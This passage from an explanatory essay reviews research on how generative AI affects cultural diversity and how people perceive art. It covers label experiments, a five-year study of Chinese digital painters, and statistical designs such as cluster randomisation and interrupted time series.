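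The effect on a culture can also grow faster than the number of users. Suppose two stories are unusually similar only if both writers used AI. If 10% of writers use it, both writers used it in 1% of pairs of stories (0.1 × 0.1). If 80% use it, that share rises to 64%. A survey of published fiction could therefore find almost no loss of diversity in the first years and a large loss later, even if AI's effect on each user stayed the same.

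Evidence from published writing is less clear. Juzek found that the model favoured words with similar meanings across languages, such as verbs for "emphasise" in 24 of the 34 languages. This could make writing around the world more alike, but the finding is about the model's output. He also cites a 2025 study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues, which found more chatbot-style vocabulary but no clear evidence that articles had become more uniform.

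### Judging human art beside AI art

AI art may also change how people see human art. The experiment described earlier, in which 119 people rated labelled images, was the first of six that Horton, White and Iyengar published in 2023. In a later one, 789 people judged the same two paintings in the same order. The second painting was always labelled as human-made, and people found it more creative when the first was labelled as AI-made than when it was labelled as human-made. The researchers found the same pattern among 709 people chosen to represent the US population.

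The contrast with AI apparently made human work look better. But these experiments can only measure the effect of seeing one more AI picture. People in the comparison group today have probably seen hundreds of them online, and may already judge every human painting against them.

Malecki and colleagues also asked participants about careers in the arts. Support averaged 5.47 out of 7 among people who had seen no picture, 5.63 among those shown a picture credited to AI, and 5.89 among those shown one credited to a human. Only the difference between the first and last groups was significant, and the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. AI had made all the pictures, so believing that the artist was human may have been enough to make art seem a more worthwhile career. The researchers found no sign that seeing one picture credited to AI made it seem less worthwhile.

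### Seventeen painters over five years

Slow adaptation is easier to see in people whose work depends on adapting. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, surveyed and interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. The painters first resisted AI, then adopted it for practical reasons, and later reconsidered what it meant for their identity as artists. Many adopted it reluctantly because their peers had.

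Their worries about copyright and creative labour grew as the tools spread, even as they used AI more. A researcher who measured only usage would have mistaken reluctant adoption for acceptance. An experiment that gave AI tools to isolated individuals would also have missed the pressure from peers.

The study can't show how common this path is. Only 13 painters remained in the last two years, and three of the four who left had started as professionals. If they had lost work to AI, their departure would have made the remaining group look more accepting. Thirteen people are also too few to estimate a percentage reliably. If, hypothetically, 8 of 13 painters approved of AI, the 95% confidence interval for painters in general would run from about 32% to 86%. The tools also improved enormously over the five years, so the painters were getting used to something that kept changing.

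### Designs for whole populations

When people influence one another, researchers can randomise whole places or platforms. A newspaper company could stagger the introduction of an AI writing tool across its local papers in random order, and researchers could compare the papers that have it with those still waiting. Colleagues who copy each other's phrases would then be in the same group. Readers who follow several papers would make the comparison less clear, so the papers should serve towns that are far apart.

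Such studies need many places, because people in the same place resemble each other. The effective sample size is the number of participants divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of participants in each place and ρ measures how similar they are. With 20 towns, 500 participants in each and a ρ of 0.02, the divisor is 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11, so the 10,000 participants provide only as much information as about 900 unrelated people.

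If a change reaches everyone at once, researchers can use an interrupted time series. They measure an outcome repeatedly before the change, project its trend forward, and compare the projection with what happens. For example, if a streaming service began labelling AI songs, researchers could see whether plays of those songs suddenly dropped. Plays of human songs over the same weeks would help them rule out a holiday or an app redesign as the cause. The method works less well when the effect is gradual. ChatGPT's release had a precise date, but its influence on podcast vocabulary appeared over many months.

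To find out whether a culture is getting used to AI labels, researchers could repeat a label experiment every year with new participants, keeping the texts, labels, questions and recruitment method the same. New participants wouldn't have grown tired of the study, so a shrinking label effect would suggest that attitudes outside it had changed. A group that saw no labels would help show whether people had warmed to AI or had come to value the human label less.

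Detecting a fall in the label effect from 0.2 to 0.1 SD between two years would take about 6,300 people each year, because the fall is an interaction between label and year. An AI picture from 2026 may also look crude in 2031, which could make the label effect larger or smaller. Researchers could check for this by adding a second set of pictures each year, made with current tools, and comparing its label effect with that of the original set.
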